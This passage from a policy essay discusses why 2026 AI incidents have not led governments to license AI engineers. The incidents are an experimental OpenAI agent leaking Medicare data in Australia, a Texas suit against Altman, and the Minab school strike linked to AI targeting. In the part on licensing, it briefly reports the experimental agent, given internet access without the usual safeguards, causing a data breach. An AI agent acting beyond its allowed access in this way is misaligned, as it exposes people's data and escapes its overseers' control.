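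Burnham mainly warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. The agent incidents make that warning more believable, and the part of the compact on disclosing incidents would address what went wrong in Australia. But unlike Australia's review, the speech does not seem to be a response to one event.

The incidents have not produced a bill in Britain either. A parliamentary committee called for dedicated AI legislation in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. Negotiating principles among the G20 could take most of the year, and the members would then have to turn them into national law. A compact would at most bind governments, and each government would choose whether to put the resulting duties on companies, executives or engineers.

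### Why nobody proposed to license the engineers

The Australian Computer Society (ACS), which represents technology workers, came closest to making a proposal about individuals. In response to the November announcement, it asked the government to "set clear capability requirements" for people who independently test high-risk AI models or investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where those people were in the plan and how anyone would know they could do the job.

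Like a license for auditors, this would cover the people who examine AI models rather than those who build them. The request is reasonable because the AI Safety Institute will need staff able to evaluate models from the world's richest technology companies. The society also certifies technology professionals, so it would have an interest in any such requirement, as BCS did when it responded to the Post Office scandal. The government does not appear to have taken up the idea.

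Sharma had already published a plan for licensing engineers the year before, and she defended it again in October, while the incidents were in the news. But she did not present a license as a quick fix, and no legislator seems to have turned her plan into a bill. By comparison, the engineers of California and Texas already had organized campaigns, with members, officers and draft laws, when their disasters happened.

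Geography is probably the larger obstacle for a country like Australia. OpenAI builds its models mainly in the United States. Australia cannot easily require engineers there to sit an Australian exam, and the threat of losing an Australian licence would not deter an engineer who had never wanted to work in Australia. But the company has Australian customers, and the government can require it to meet Australian standards before selling to them. Most countries are in the same position, because only a few have frontier developers of their own.

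The United States could license the engineers, which might have helped a little. Somebody gave an experimental agent internet access without the usual safeguards, and a licensed engineer might have insisted on closer monitoring. A professional code might also have required the staff who recorded the breach by August 12 to make sure Australia heard about it promptly. But such codes usually concern danger to the public, and an engineer could honestly have judged that a leak of file names and aggregate statistics posed little danger. Requiring the company to report within days is simpler and does not depend on anyone's judgment of how bad the incident was.

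### A suit against Altman and the strike on Minab

Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Altman himself as well as OpenAI in Collin County, though over a different kind of harm. According to Bot Mutiny, the suit alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and broke Texas laws on consumer protection and children's online safety.

The case shows that a government can sometimes sue an individual without a new law or a license. Consumer protection law already covers what a business tells its customers, which an attorney general can often establish from advertisements and public statements. The same approach would not have worked for the Medicare breach, because Australians had never heard of OpenAI's experimental agent and nobody had told them it was safe. Texas was the first state to license software engineers, but it sued the chief executive, whose public statements are easy to find, and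 did not try to identify the engineers responsible for how ChatGPT treats children.

The deadliest event of 2026 with a possible connection to AI was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab, during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reports in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what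 part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The Merrimack Valley explosions killed one man and led to a licensing requirement within four months. The Minab strike killed far more people, but it does not appear to have led any government to propose licensing AI engineers. One reason is that nobody has publicly established what went wrong. Two months after the explosions, the NTSB said that the gas company's plan should have had a licensed engineer's seal. By November 26, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab. Without them, people can blame the software, the intelligence or the officers who approved the target, depending on what they already believed.

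If old intelligence was the main cause, a better-qualified AI engineer would not have saved the school. The military is also unlike most customers because it chooses its own targets, investigates its own mistakes and can keep the results secret, and civilian licensing boards have little say over what it does. So Minab is weak evidence about how a legislature would treat an AI accident at a hospital or a power company.

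### What small incidents cannot show

The causes of the agent incidents, by contrast, are fairly well known, but the incidents did too little damage to put much pressure on anyone. No bereaved families lobbied Parliament, as the families of the 737 MAX victims lobbied Congress, and no coroner or public inquiry had to decide whether a particular person had been careless. The breach embarrassed the Australian government, but ministers could respond by promising that they would hear about the next one sooner.

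A small incident also raises easier questions than a large one. The main complaint in Australia was about late notice, so the natural remedy was a reporting rule. If an AI system caused hundreds of deaths, people would want to know who had approved its release and whether anyone had warned of the danger. No government had to answer those questions in 2026. Ministers were content to regulate companies after a leak of statistics, but that is weak evidence that they would be content to do so after a disaster.

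It is also early. The White House announced its December deadlines only ten weeks after Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach, well inside Birkland's two-year window. Australia's bill may change a great deal before it becomes law, and legislators could drop the criminal offense or extend it to executives.

The small incidents may matter more as a group, given the research DeLeo and colleagues cite on repeated experience with a problem. OpenAI's 19 published cases and Anthropic's disclosures are that kind of experience. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) attributes growing worldwide unease about advanced AI to a string of hacking incidents at the two companies.
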